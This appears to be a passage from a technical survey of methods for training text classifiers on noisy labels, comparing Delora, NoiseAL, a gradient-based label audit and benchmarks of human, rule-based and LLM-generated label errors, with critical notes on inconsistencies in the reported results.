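In *Weed Out, Then Harvest*, Yuan and colleagues aim to stop a network from reinforcing its own selection mistakes. Their method, Delora, finds the wrong labels before training the final classifier.

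Delora uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's weights and learns a small correction to them, the product of two thin matrices. It adds two such adapters to Llama 3.1, one meant to fit correct labels and the other to fit wrong ones. A penalty controls how fast each can change:

penalty = t^a × (change in the clean adapter) + t^(−b) × (change in the noisy adapter),

where t is the epoch, a and b are positive settings, and the changes are measured from the previous epoch. The clean adapter can move freely at first, when networks mostly learn correct labels, and the noisy one can move later, when memorisation begins. Delora trusts a label if the clean adapter gives it a lower loss than the noisy adapter does. If a football report carries the label Business and the adapters give that label 2% and 50%, the losses are 3.9 and 0.7, so Delora treats the label as wrong. (The printed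 formula for the probability that a label is clean has this comparison backwards.)

Delora's adapters learn to tell correct labels from wrong ones using examples as well as timing. GPT-4o first labels every training text without seeing any examples. Where its label matches the given one, Delora uses the text as an example of correct labelling. Delora creates examples of wrong labelling by changing labels at random. After Delora sorts the texts, GPT-4o relabels the suspect ones using trusted examples, and a new classifier trains on all the texts.

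GPT-4o's agreement with a label is strong evidence that the label is correct, even though GPT-4o classifies only 71.4% of TREC's test questions correctly. Suppose its errors are unrelated to the injected ones and fall evenly on the five wrong classes. At 40% noise, it agrees with a correct label in 0.6 × 71.4%, or 42.8%, of cases and with a wrong label in 0.4 × (100% − 71.4%) ÷ 5, or 2.3%. About 95% of the labels it agrees with are then correct, and at 60% noise 89% still are. These figures are the same for uniform noise and a pair flip. Outside knowledge can therefore identify the true classes under a pair flip above 50%, which the noisy data alone cannot do.

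### Accuracy with injected noise

Each noisy cell lists uniform flipping first and the pair flip second. All figures are test accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs.

| Dataset | Method | Clean labels | 20% noise | 40% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | BERT | 97.2 | 94.6 / 93.6 | 87.5 / 85.7 |
| TREC | NoiseAL | | 97.2 / 96.8 | 96.4 / 95.8 |
| TREC | Llama 3.1 8B | 98.6 | 95.2 / 94.2 | 90.2 / 87.4 |
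| TREC | Delora | | 98.5 / 98.3 | 97.6 / 97.4 |
| AG News | BERT | 94.1 | 90.7 / 90.3 | 84.4 / 84.3 |
| AG News | NoiseAL | | 93.9 / 93.9 | 93.1 / 93.1 |
| AG News | Llama 3.1 8B | 96.2 | 91.5 / 91.7 | 88.4 / 88.9 |
| AG News | Delora | | 95.6 / 95.8 | 95.3 / 95.2 |
| 20 Newsgroups | BERT | 85.0 | 78.8 / 75.3 | 66.6 / 60.2 |
| 20 Newsgroups | NoiseAL | | 84.8 / 84.7 | 83.3 / 82.8 |
| 20 Newsgroups | Llama 3.1 8B | 88.1 | 83.9 / 83.0 | 72.8 / 63.8 |
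| 20 Newsgroups | Delora | | 88.5 / 88.4 | 82.2 / 79.6 |

On TREC and AG News, both methods stay within about 1.5 points of the clean-label score at 40% noise. They also score higher than the language models they use. Without any training examples, GPT-3.5 scores 61.6% on TREC, 82.9% on AG News and 69.3% on 20 Newsgroups, and GPT-4o scores 71.4%, 84.5% and 72.2%.

The noise type matters most on 20 Newsgroups, where the 40% pair flip lowers BERT's accuracy by six points more than uniform noise does, and Llama's by nine points more. With 20 classes, uniform noise gives each wrong label only about 2% of a class's examples, so the correct label leads the next most common one by 58 points, compared with 20 under the pair flip. The classes are also usually numbered alphabetically, which puts similar groups such as baseball and hockey next to each other. Flipping to the next class therefore often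 produces a plausible mistake, unlike on AG News. NoiseAL reduces the gap between the two noise types to half a point, and Delora reduces it to 2.6 points.

Smaller gaps may be due to chance. On the SST-2 film reviews, where the two noise types are identical, Yuan and colleagues still report different accuracies for them at 40% noise: 75.0% and 68.8% for unprotected RoBERTa, and 70.6% and 74.3% for ELR, a comparison method, with BERT. Results on TREC vary less between runs, but the gaps of 1.7 points for BERT and 2.8 for Llama are still weak evidence about the effect of noise type.

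### How strong the comparisons are

The AG News scores for unprotected BERT are surprisingly low. Yuan and colleagues chose each model by its accuracy on clean validation labels, which should help BERT at least as much as the noisy validation labels in Zhu and colleagues' experiments. But Yuan and colleagues' BERT scores 84.4% with 40% uniform noise, about what Zhu and colleagues measured *without* early stopping. NoiseAL's advantage shrinks from about nine points to less than one if it is compared with the 92.4% and 92.3% that Zhu and colleagues' BERT reached with early stopping.

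NoiseAL's advantage also shrinks on TREC, but more of it remains. It beats the peak BERT accuracies that Qiao and colleagues report by 2.3 points under uniform noise and 6.8 under the pair flip, instead of by nine and ten. At a 40% pair flip, SelfMix scores 89.0% on TREC and 87.8% on AG News in the NoiseAL comparison, compared with 94.1% and 92.8% in its own paper. Choosing the best test epoch probably explains only part of these differences.

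NoiseAL also scored lower when Yuan and colleagues reran it on Llama to compare it with Delora. It reached 77.1% and 75.8% on 20 Newsgroups at 40% noise, six to seven points below its original results with BERT. Those original results are higher than Delora's, so Delora leads on this dataset only when compared with the rerun. Three people worked on both the NoiseAL and Delora papers, so the rerun is not an independent replication.

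Ignoring the noisy labels and classifying the texts directly with a language model can be a better choice than these methods. On SST-5, which grades film reviews on a five-point scale, GPT-4o alone scored 70.5%, while Delora scored 55.6% at 40% uniform noise and Llama trained on clean labels scored 58.1%. On the IMDB film reviews, GPT-3.5 scored 90.8% without training data, close to the 91.7% that NoiseAL scored with 40% noise.

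The baselines Delora is compared with for finding wrong labels are also weak. On TREC, small-loss selection does no better than random choice. But in Zhu and colleagues' experiments, BERT's losses separated wrong labels from correct ones well, even at a 40% pair flip on AG News. The other baseline is to ask GPT-4o whether each label is right. About 70% of the labels it accepts on TREC are correct, which at 20% noise is worse than picking labels at random, since about 80% of those would be correct. By the calculation above, keeping only the labels that match GPT-4o's own answers should do far better, but Delora is not compared with this simple method.

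Several scores in the NoiseAL paper also appear twice. In the main table, the comparison methods SCE and ELR have the same scores as each other in five AG News results. The appendix gives different scores for SCE, including 86.2% instead of 89.5% at a 40% pair flip. Both of BERT's TREC scores at 40% noise reappear, with the same standard deviations, among the AG News results for text-dependent errors. At least one of each pair is probably a copying mistake, so the TREC baselines may be wrong.

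### Which parts of the methods matter

Yuan and colleagues removed parts of NoiseAL one at a time. The table shows accuracy at 40% noise, again with uniform flipping first.

| Part removed | AG News | 20 Newsgroups |
|---|---|---|
| none | 93.1 / 93.1 | 83.3 / 82.8 |
| the second network | 86.4 / 80.5 | 75.6 / 66.0 |
| the moving threshold | 87.8 / 90.3 | 76.7 / 65.5 |
| the relabelled texts | 92.1 / 92.5 | 82.6 / 82.0 |

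The second network matters far more than the new labels, especially under the pair flip. Training on the texts that GPT-3.5 relabelled adds less than one point on these datasets, but three points on TREC under uniform noise.

For TREC, the paper reports that removing the second network lowers accuracy by 6.4 points under uniform noise and 23.4 under the pair flip. The second figure is unreliable because every pair-flip result in the TREC ablation except the full method's is identical to the one for SST-2. The results on AG News and 20 Newsgroups support the same conclusion, with smaller losses of 12.6 and 16.8 points.

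GPT-4o seems to matter more in Delora. Yuan and colleagues report these results for TREC at 40% noise:

| Version | Uniform | Pair flip |
|---|---|---|
| full method | 97.6 | 97.4 |
| without training on known correct and wrong labels | 92.0 | 90.8 |
| without the relabelled texts | 94.3 | 91.5 |
| Llama alone | 90.2 | 87.4 |

In the second row, GPT-4o is not used to find wrong labels, and Delora loses most of its gain over Llama. Removing the penalty on the adapters reduces the gain by about as much, so the gain can't be neatly divided between outside knowledge and the timing of memorisation.

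Delora's reported results are inconsistent in two places. Without the relabelled texts, the classifier trains only on labels that Delora trusts. According to the paper, this group has about 2,900 questions and 99% correct labels under both noise types, yet the final accuracies differ by 2.8 points. Also, removing the penalty gives 92.0% under uniform noise in one table but 77.8% in another, for what appears to be the same experiment.

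At 60% noise on TREC, Delora scores 84.5% under uniform flipping and 72.0% under the pair flip. The second score is about what GPT-4o achieves alone. Llama without protection against noise scores 56.2% under the pair flip. This is hard to explain, because even a network that memorised every label would score only about 40%.

### Results on errors from rules and people

Both methods also improve accuracy when the label errors are real. The labels in the first five rows come from automatic rules, and those in the last row come from an online marketplace. ChemProt covers interactions between chemicals and proteins, and SemEval covers relations between words in a sentence.

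| Dataset | Noise rate | Unprotected | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 38.6% | 67.3 (BERT) | 78.8 (NoiseAL) |
| ChemProt | 22.9% | 64.8 (BERT) | 71.0 (NoiseAL) |
| SemEval | 16.0% | 71.4 (BERT) | 81.5 (NoiseAL) |
| Yorùbá headlines | 33.3% | 67.0 (Llama) | 78.6 (Delora) |
| Hausa headlines | 50.4% | 49.8 (Llama) | 60.1 (Delora) |
| AlleNoise | 15.0% | 65.8 (Llama) | 76.3 (Delora) |

On TREC, at nearly the same noise rate, BERT scores about 19 points lower when the wrong labels come from labelling rules than when they are injected by flipping, and NoiseAL scores about 17 points lower. Tests with injected noise therefore greatly overstate how well NoiseAL would restore accuracy on rule-labelled questions.

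### Checking the labels after memorisation

SelfMix, NoiseAL and Delora all require a new training run. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (November 2026) instead examines a model that has already memorised its labels, when the loss no longer reveals much. Its label-swap audit uses gradients, which show how training on an example would change each weight. For a text with label y, it takes the gradient g(y) over part of the network and divides the absolute values by their sum:

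q(y) = |g(y)| / Σ|g(y)|.

This "allocation" records which weights would change most, but not the overall size of the change. The gradient contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives the label. Once the model has memorised a wrong label with 99.9% confidence, this factor is only 0.001, but the division cancels it.

The audit then works as follows.

1. Average the allocations of all texts that carry each label.
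2. For each text, find the other class whose average its allocation most resembles.
3. Recalculate the allocation as if the text carried that class's label.
4. Flag the text if the new allocation fits the new class better than the old one fitted the given label.

A text's fit here is its similarity to the average for its label minus its highest similarity to any other label's average. The audit needs no clean labels and no chosen threshold. It proposes the class from step 2 as the correction and estimates the noise rate as the share of texts it flags. That estimate equals εR/P, where ε is the true noise rate, R is the share of wrong labels that the audit flags, and P is the share of flags that are right. The estimate is too low if the audit misses many errors but raises few false alarms.

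The audit's text experiments used the human labels of NoisyAG-News and 40% uniform noise in three other tasks. MNLI is a three-class task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. SST-2 and QQP (judging whether two questions mean the same) have two classes, so uniform noise in them is also a pair flip. AUC again measures how well a score separates wrong labels from correct ones, and the estimates are ranges over five runs.

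| Model | Dataset | AUC, loss | AUC, audit | True noise rate | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | NoisyAG-News | 0.550 | 0.765 | 37.4% | 0.6–1.0% |
| DeBERTa | NoisyAG-News | 0.460 | 0.716 | 37.4% | 1.1–3.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | NoisyAG-News | 0.654 | 0.775 | 37.4% | 5.3–8.1% |
| RoBERTa | MNLI | 0.572 | 0.713 | 40.1% | 3.3–5.8% |
| DeBERTa | MNLI | 0.536 | 0.816 | 40.1% | 7.9–14.2% |
| RoBERTa | SST-2 | 0.566 | 0.661 | 39.4% | 7.9–12.6% |
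| DeBERTa | SST-2 | 0.571 | 0.703 | 39.4% | 5.7–26.5% |
| RoBERTa | QQP | 0.655 | 0.714 | 38.8% | 2.3–46.7% |
| DeBERTa | QQP | 0.513 | 0.645 | 38.8% | 2.2–5.3% |

The audit ranks suspicious labels better than the loss does in every row. The high estimates for RoBERTa on QQP come from three runs in which the model had not memorised the wrong labels.

However, the audit is nearly useless for counting errors in text after memorisation. For RoBERTa on NoisyAG-News, it flags about 2% of the wrong labels. It estimates that 0.6% to 1.0% of the labels are wrong, which is no higher than some of its estimates for image datasets with clean labels, so a low estimate doesn't show that a text dataset is clean. The audit works much better on images, with an average AUC of 0.949, compared with 0.723 on text. The paper's retraining gains of up to 47 points come only from images, as do its tests with asymmetric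 noise on more than two classes.

The estimates depend heavily on when in training they are made. After one epoch on MNLI, SST-2 and QQP, before the models had memorised the errors, they were between 40.2% and 46.8%, close to the true rates. TracIn, which combines gradients from several saved stages of training, reached an AUC of about 0.84 on NoisyAG-News with all three models. An early version of a text classifier is therefore better for checking labels than the final one.

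## Errors made by people and by labelling rules

With early stopping, BERT loses only about two points of accuracy on AG News when uniform or pair flipping makes 40% of the labels wrong. Human errors on the same benchmark reduce accuracy far more. For *NoisyAG-News*, Huang, Liang and colleagues (2024) had 60 non-experts relabel 50,000 AG News training texts, 12,500 from each class. The annotators were split into three groups of 20, and each group labelled every text once. The groups chose the published label 77% to 79% of the time.

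Huang and colleagues then combined the three labels in different ways to make training sets with different noise rates.

| Set | Which label a text gets | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Best | the published label if any annotator chose it, otherwise one of the three at random | about 10% |
| Medium | the majority label | about 20% |
| Worst | a wrong label if any annotator chose one, otherwise the published label | about 38% |

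Annotators tended to mislabel the same texts. If all texts were equally hard, all three annotators would be right on about 47% of them and all three wrong on about 1%. The noise rates of the best and worst sets imply that all three were right on 62% and all three wrong on 10%.

The worst set exaggerates ordinary human error. Suppose 75% of people would label a story correctly and the rest would all choose the same wrong class. A majority vote of three people would mislabel the story 16% of the time, while the rule for the worst set would mislabel it 58% of the time.

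Some of the annotators' "errors" may also be reasonable readings. All three annotators rejected the published label on about 10% of the texts, whereas Liu and colleagues found only 0.61% of AG News labels doubtful. A story about a software company's profits could belong in Business or Sci/Tech. The test labels follow AG News's own choice, so a classifier that learns the annotators' choice loses accuracy even if their choice is better.

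### Which topics people confuse

Annotators recognised World and Sports stories much more reliably than Business and Sci/Tech stories. They often labelled Business stories as World, and Sci/Tech stories as World or Business. A pair flip that follows the class numbering reproduces little of this pattern.

Individual annotators also differed. One correctly labelled 93% of the Business stories in a sample but only 25% of the Sci/Tech stories. Only 53% of the stories this annotator labelled Business were Business stories. Another correctly labelled 29% of the Business stories and 70% of the Sci/Tech stories. These figures are rough because Huang and colleagues checked only 5% of each annotator's work, or about 125 texts, but a single transition matrix seems to average over people with quite different habits.

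### Human and injected errors at the same rate

Huang and colleagues compared the human labels with four kinds of injected noise. One kind flips labels at random using the human labels' transition matrix, so it matches how often people confuse each pair of classes but spreads the errors over all the texts in a class. The table gives BERT's test accuracy, which was 93.4% with clean labels.

| Noise | 10% | 20% | 38% |
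|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform flipping | 92.7 | 92.4 | 91.6 |
| Pair flip | 92.9 | 92.9 | 91.7 |
| Injected text-dependent noise | 92.9 | 92.2 | 91.0 |
| Random flips with the human matrix | 92.9 | 92.4 | 87.9 |
| Human labels | 90.0 | 85.8 | 77.4 |

Uniform noise at 38% lowers accuracy by 1.8 points. Switching to the human matrix lowers it by another 3.7 points because confusion between classes is uneven. Sports has relatively few errors, so other classes must have error rates above 38% and smaller leads for the correct label. The human labels themselves lower accuracy by a further 10.5 points. Their matrix is the same, so this last loss comes from which texts within each class are mislabelled.

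The loss splits similarly for the other four models in the comparison (RoBERTa, DeBERTa, BART and XLNet). At 38% noise, uneven confusion lowers their accuracy by 1.5 to 4.7 points, and the choice of texts lowers it by 9.4 to 13.1. The first range is uncertain because the paper reports two XLNet results for the same matrix noise, 86.8% and 90.3%. At 10% and 20% noise, matrix noise lowers accuracy by at most about half a point more than uniform noise, and almost all of the loss comes from the choice of texts.

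Human errors reduce accuracy even at low rates, unlike flipped labels. BERT loses between 0.34 and 0.42 points of accuracy for each percentage point of noise, depending on the set.

Injected errors can depend on the text without resembling human errors. Huang and colleagues decide whether to flip each label by multiplying the text's features by a shared set of weights. The resulting errors need not fall on ambiguous texts, and they do little more harm than uniform noise. The errors that Qiao and colleagues took from an LSTM's mistakes did far more damage, probably because they fall on texts that are hard to classify, as human errors do.

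*AlleNoise* contains a second comparison at equal noise rates. Its dataset has 502,310 product titles in 5,692 categories, and sellers on the marketplace Allegro had put 15% of the titles in the wrong category. The researchers trained the multilingual model XLM-RoBERTa without early stopping.

| Labels | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Clean | 74.9 |
| 15% uniform | 72.0 |
| 15% pair flip | 71.9 |
| 15% flips between categories the model confuses | 70.8 |
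| 15% sellers' errors | 63.7 |

The real errors lowered accuracy by 11.1 points, nearly four times as much as uniform noise did. This comparison separates the two causes less cleanly, because the fourth row uses the classifier's confusions instead of the sellers'. In many AlleNoise categories, more than half of the products have a wrong label, which hardly ever happens under the injected noise. For example, sellers often list safety shoes under ankle boots and all-season tyres under summer tyres. Part of the drop may therefore come from categories that have lost diagonal dominance.

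The 15% rate also depends partly on the researchers' choice of products. They collected 74,094 misplaced products from customer complaints and staff corrections, then added 428,216 popular products whose categories staff had checked. The rate would have been higher if they had added fewer checked products.

### Models learn human errors early

Huang and colleagues tracked memorisation on the training set with 20% errors. With randomly flipped labels, the network learned the true classes first and the wrong labels later, as in earlier studies. With human labels, its predictions matched the wrong labels from early in training, and its accuracy against the true classes of the mislabelled texts started low and fell further.

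The network also repeated the mistakes on new texts. On validation stories that people had mislabelled, it predicted the human label more often than the true one, whereas under injected noise it predicted the true label more often. In AlleNoise, the model came to predict the seller's wrong category for up to 70% of misplaced validation products. That share stayed near zero under uniform and pair-flip noise and between 2% and 8% under the two more realistic kinds of injected noise.

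Early stopping is less reliable when the validation labels are noisy, because a model that has learned the annotators' mistakes scores better on those labels. It may still help, since test accuracy on NoisyAG-News rose and then fell during training. Huang and colleagues' early-stopped RoBERTa reached 77.1% on the worst set, while the RoBERTa in the label-swap audit, which had memorised nearly the same human labels, scored 68.1%. The two studies trained their models differently, so the nine-point gap is only a rough guide to the benefit of early stopping.

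### Noise handling on human errors

Huang and colleagues tested six methods on each model. Their RoBERTa results contain a mistake in the row for no noise handling, where 14 of the 16 figures are identical to BERT's, so the table below uses RoBERTa's accuracy from the main comparison instead.

| Method | Human, 10% | Human, 20% | Human, 38% | Human matrix at random, 38% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.6 | 86.9 | 77.1 | 90.2 |
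| Label smoothing | 90.5 | 86.8 | 77.0 | 90.2 |
| Co-teaching | 90.4 | 86.9 | 77.1 | 77.9 |
| Learned noise layer | 90.1 | 86.7 | 79.5 | 70.0 |
| Known matrix | 90.4 | 87.5 | 84.6 | 90.7 |

All four methods lose a little at 10% when compared with the correct baseline row, though they appear to gain a little when compared with the misprinted one.

The paper calls the last method "CMGT" without spelling out the name. It presumably uses the true transition matrix, since the paper reports that methods with prior information work best. It recovers 7.5 of the 16.8 points that RoBERTa loses at 38% noise, and 5 to 7 points for the other models. Surprisingly, it adds only half a point when the errors have the same matrix but fall at random, possibly because correcting the boundary between classes matters mainly for ambiguous texts, which are the ones people mislabel. The learned layer, which has to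 estimate the matrix, recovers much less for most models.

Two methods fail when labels are flipped at random using the human matrix. Co-teaching loses 12 points and the learned noise layer loses 20. With DeBERTa and BART, the noise layer falls to 48.9%, about what a classifier would score if it recognised only two of the four classes. Co-teaching may discard too many texts from the classes with the most errors because their losses are high.

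On AlleNoise, the best of nine methods gained 0.02 points over ordinary training. Early-learning regularisation, one of the nine, had gained 1.3 points under a pair flip. Success on injected noise therefore did not predict success on the sellers' errors.

### News headlines labelled by keywords

Labelling rules also produce systematic errors. Zhu and colleagues trained a multilingual BERT on the keyword-labelled headlines in Yorùbá (1,340 training texts, seven classes) and Hausa (2,045 texts, five classes). The figures are test accuracy averaged over ten runs.

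| Training | Yorùbá, 33% wrong | Hausa, 50% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clean labels | 74.5 | 83.6 |
| Noisy labels, early stopping | 64.7 | 47.0 |
| Noisy labels, no early stopping | 63.9 | 47.0 |
| With the true matrix | 66.0 | 46.6 |
| With label smoothing | 65.4 | 46.4 |
| With the noise layer | 61.3 | 35.4 |
| With Co-teaching | 61.4 | 31.7 |

Early stopping makes no difference on Hausa, and no method gains more than 1.2 points on either language. The transition matrix for Hausa, calculated from Zhu and colleagues' counts, shows part of the reason.

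| True class | Health | Nigeria | Politics | Africa | World |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 39% | 19% | 0% | 8% | 34% |
| Nigeria | 0% | 35% | 1% | 10% | 53% |
| Politics | 0% | 33% | 39% | 9% | 19% |
| Africa | 1% | 13% | 2% | 50% | 34% |
| World | 0% | 12% | 3% | 10% | 75% |

The rules label more Nigeria headlines as World than as Nigeria, so this class loses diagonal dominance. Health and Politics keep it by only five or six points. The loss of dominance can't explain the whole fall in accuracy, because Nigeria headlines make up 22% of the training set and BERT's accuracy drops by 36.6 points, to slightly below the share of correct labels (49.6%). Correcting for the true noise matrix should help if the errors depend only on the class, but it does not help here.

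A keyword rule gives a network an easy pattern to learn, much as the news agencies' names did in Garg and colleagues' experiment. Zhu and colleagues' loss measurements are consistent with this. At early stopping, a wrong label had a higher loss than a correct one in 77% of random pairs for Yorùbá and 65% for Hausa, compared with over 95% on AG News with 70% uniform noise. Small-loss selection relies on wrong labels having higher losses, so this weaker separation helps to explain Co-teaching's 15-point drop on Hausa.

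Zhu and colleagues conclude that rule errors can be harder for BERT than high rates of injected noise. The difference in dataset size weakens this comparison. AG News has over 50 times as many training texts as Hausa, and Zhu and colleagues did not inject random errors into the Hausa headlines. The TREC results in the NoiseAL paper are better evidence because they cover both kinds of error on the same questions.

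### Other methods and annotator disagreement

Agro and Aldarmaki returned to these headlines in *Handling Realistic Label Noise in BERT Text Classification*. Their best method, CETA, trains two classifiers on top of one shared network and uses only examples on which they agree. It reached 68.1% on Yorùbá and 49.3% on Hausa, 3.3 and 2.3 points above ordinary BERT. Combining several models trained on different parts of the data gained 2.9 points on Yorùbá and almost nothing on Hausa.

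These gains are uncertain because Agro and Aldarmaki seem to have compared their own runs with Zhu and colleagues' baseline. The two scores they give for ordinary BERT, and the standard deviations, are identical to figures in Zhu and colleagues' paper. On clean Yorùbá labels, Agro and Aldarmaki's BERT scored 1.8 points higher than Zhu and colleagues', which could account for much of the gain in that language. Co-teaching scored 48.1% on Hausa in their runs and 31.7% in Zhu and colleagues', a far larger difference than any method's advantage.

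They also tried removing texts with high losses, computed by models that had not trained on those texts, as in confident learning. This lowered the share of wrong labels only from 33% to 31% in Yorùbá and from 50% to 47% in Hausa.

To study human errors, Agro and Aldarmaki replaced correct labels with other annotators' answers in two datasets where several people had labelled the same examples. The task in TweetNLP is to identify the part of speech of words in tweets, and the task in SNLI is to identify how two sentences are related. The table gives ordinary BERT's accuracy.

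| Dataset | Training examples | Clean | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TweetNLP | 11,565 | 91.0 | 82.1 | 74.5 | 73.0 |
| SNLI | 363,043 | 85.0 | 84.8 | 83.8 | 82.0 |

CETA did worse than ordinary BERT in all six noisy conditions, and no method gained more than a point. Losses on SNLI were small, so errors taken from people are not always so harmful. Agro and Aldarmaki suggest that many SNLI labels are ambiguous. In one example, the first sentence describes a man playing a seven-string bass and the second says he is playing an old guitar. The published label is "no relationship", and the label counted as an error is "contradiction". SNLI also has 31 times as many training examples as TweetNLP, which may explain as much of the difference in losses as ambiguity does.

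### Labels written by language models

Language models make their own systematic errors. In *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters label four training sets without giving it any labelled examples, then trained BERT on those labels. NumClaim is a two-class set of financial sentences. The second column gives Llama's accuracy on the test texts, which roughly indicates how accurate its training labels are.

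| Dataset | Llama 3 | BERT trained on its labels | With Co-teaching | With SiDyP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NumClaim | 89.9 | 90.5 | 92.3 | 93.6 |
| TREC | 81.8 | 80.6 | 80.2 | 84.8 |
| SemEval | 47.5 | 51.6 | 52.5 | 64.3 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 74.0 | 71.2 | 71.0 | 72.7 |

BERT ends up about as accurate as the model that labelled its data, except on SemEval, where it is four points more accurate. Injected errors reduced accuracy much less. With 20% of the TREC labels flipped, Yuan and colleagues' BERT scored about 94%, roughly 13 points higher than BERT scores here with roughly 18% of labels wrong.

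The noise rate alone does not reliably predict how much accuracy a classifier loses. When Llama's prompt included six labelled examples, the accuracy of its labels on TREC rose to 84.0%, but the accuracy of BERT trained on those labels fell to 77.7%. On SemEval, Ye and colleagues compared Llama's labels with injected noise at 50%. BERT scored 65.1% under uniform flipping, 51.6% with Llama's labels and 41.0% under a pair flip, which at this rate makes the wrong label as common as the correct one. Llama's errors were uneven across the classes, and other language models confused similar pairs of classes.

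SiDyP, their method, relabels texts in four steps.

1. Train BERT on the noisy labels and record how far each text's vector is from its given label during training.
2. Treat the texts with the largest distances as suspect, up to the estimated noise rate.
3. Give each text one or more candidate labels, according to the labels of its nearest neighbours among the trusted texts.
4. Train a diffusion model, which turns random numbers into a label through many small corrections, to predict these candidates from the text and its noisy label. When it predicts one of a text's candidates, give that candidate more weight.

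SiDyP raises BERT's accuracy by an average of about seven points, mostly because of a large gain on SemEval. On 20 Newsgroups, BERT with SiDyP still scores below Llama. Neighbours can correct a label only if most of their own labels are right, so the method should work less well where Llama mislabels a whole group of similar texts.

Ye and colleagues trained BERT on SemEval with labels from 164 hand-written rules. Of these labels, 16% were wrong, and BERT scored 84.1% with no protection against label noise. Yuan and colleagues reported 71.4% for BERT and 81.5% for NoiseAL at the same noise rate. If both groups used the same data, ordinary BERT with good settings beats NoiseAL on SemEval.

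In *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels*, Merdjanovska, Golde and Akbik (2026) examined whether a trained model repeats its labeller's mistakes. They compared the errors XLM-RoBERTa made on test texts with those of the language model that had labelled its training data. When XLM-RoBERTa missed a name, the language model had also made an error there 79% of the time. When XLM-RoBERTa gave a name the wrong type, which is the mistake most like a text classification error, the language model had also made an error there 55% of the time. Some overlap would occur without any copying, because the same names are hard for both models.

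Checking can make language-model labels much cleaner. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, Qwen3.8-27B wrote messages to fit given answers, then answered each message without seeing the intended answer. The researchers kept only the messages where the model's answer matched the intended one. A model from another family disagreed with 37 of the 1,065 test labels, or 3.5%.

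These disagreements only slightly favour the confusable classes used in the study's pair flip. In 16 of the 33 disagreements on multiple-choice questions, the alternative label was the flip's target, compared with about nine expected by chance. When the targets were chosen without any of the disputed messages, the count fell to 11. Based on the study's injected-noise runs, 3.5% wrong labels would lower accuracy by an estimated 0.1 points if they were uniform and 1.3 points if they followed the pair flip.

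That estimate may understate the damage. Qwen labelled both the training and test messages, so when a classifier copies a consistent Qwen mistake, the mistake is scored as correct. Such a mistake shows up only if the second model does not make it too. The trained classifier was wrong on 40% of the disputed messages and 12% of the others, so the doubtful labels fall on harder texts, as they do in NoisyAG-News.

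### Varying the rate of realistic errors

Agro and Aldarmaki point out that few text classification datasets have both noisy and clean labels. Most of these have only one noise rate, so they can't be used to measure how accuracy falls as realistic noise rises. NoisyAG-News has three rates, but the rule for combining annotators' labels changes with the rate. The least noisy set has errors only on stories that all three annotators got wrong, while the noisiest also has errors on stories that only one annotator got wrong.

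Wu, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *NoisywikiHow*, tried to imitate human errors at any chosen rate. The task is to match a step from a how-to article, such as "Check calories on food packaging", to one of 158 goals, such as "Losing Weight". To create an error, they kept the label and replaced the step with a very similar one from another category. The accuracy of BART, a pre-trained language model, fell from 61.7% on clean data to 58.9% at 20% noise, 54.6% at 40% and 49.8% at 60%.

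As with real errors, the losses of correct and wrong labels overlap, and Co-teaching mostly does worse than ordinary training. But BART's accuracy held up better over 20 epochs than under uniform noise at the same rate, the opposite of what happened in NoisyAG-News and AlleNoise. This is probably because of how Wu and colleagues build the errors. They take the replacement steps from material outside the clean dataset, and much of that material is about goals that are not among the 158 classes. Such steps resemble the off-topic texts in Liu and colleagues' benchmark, which did little harm.

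NoisyAG-News would allow a cleaner test. Researchers could start with the majority labels, correct a random half or three-quarters of the human errors, and retrain. This would reduce the noise rate from 20% to 10% or 5% while keeping the remaining errors typical of the annotators. They could then compare the resulting accuracy curve directly with the one for flipped labels.
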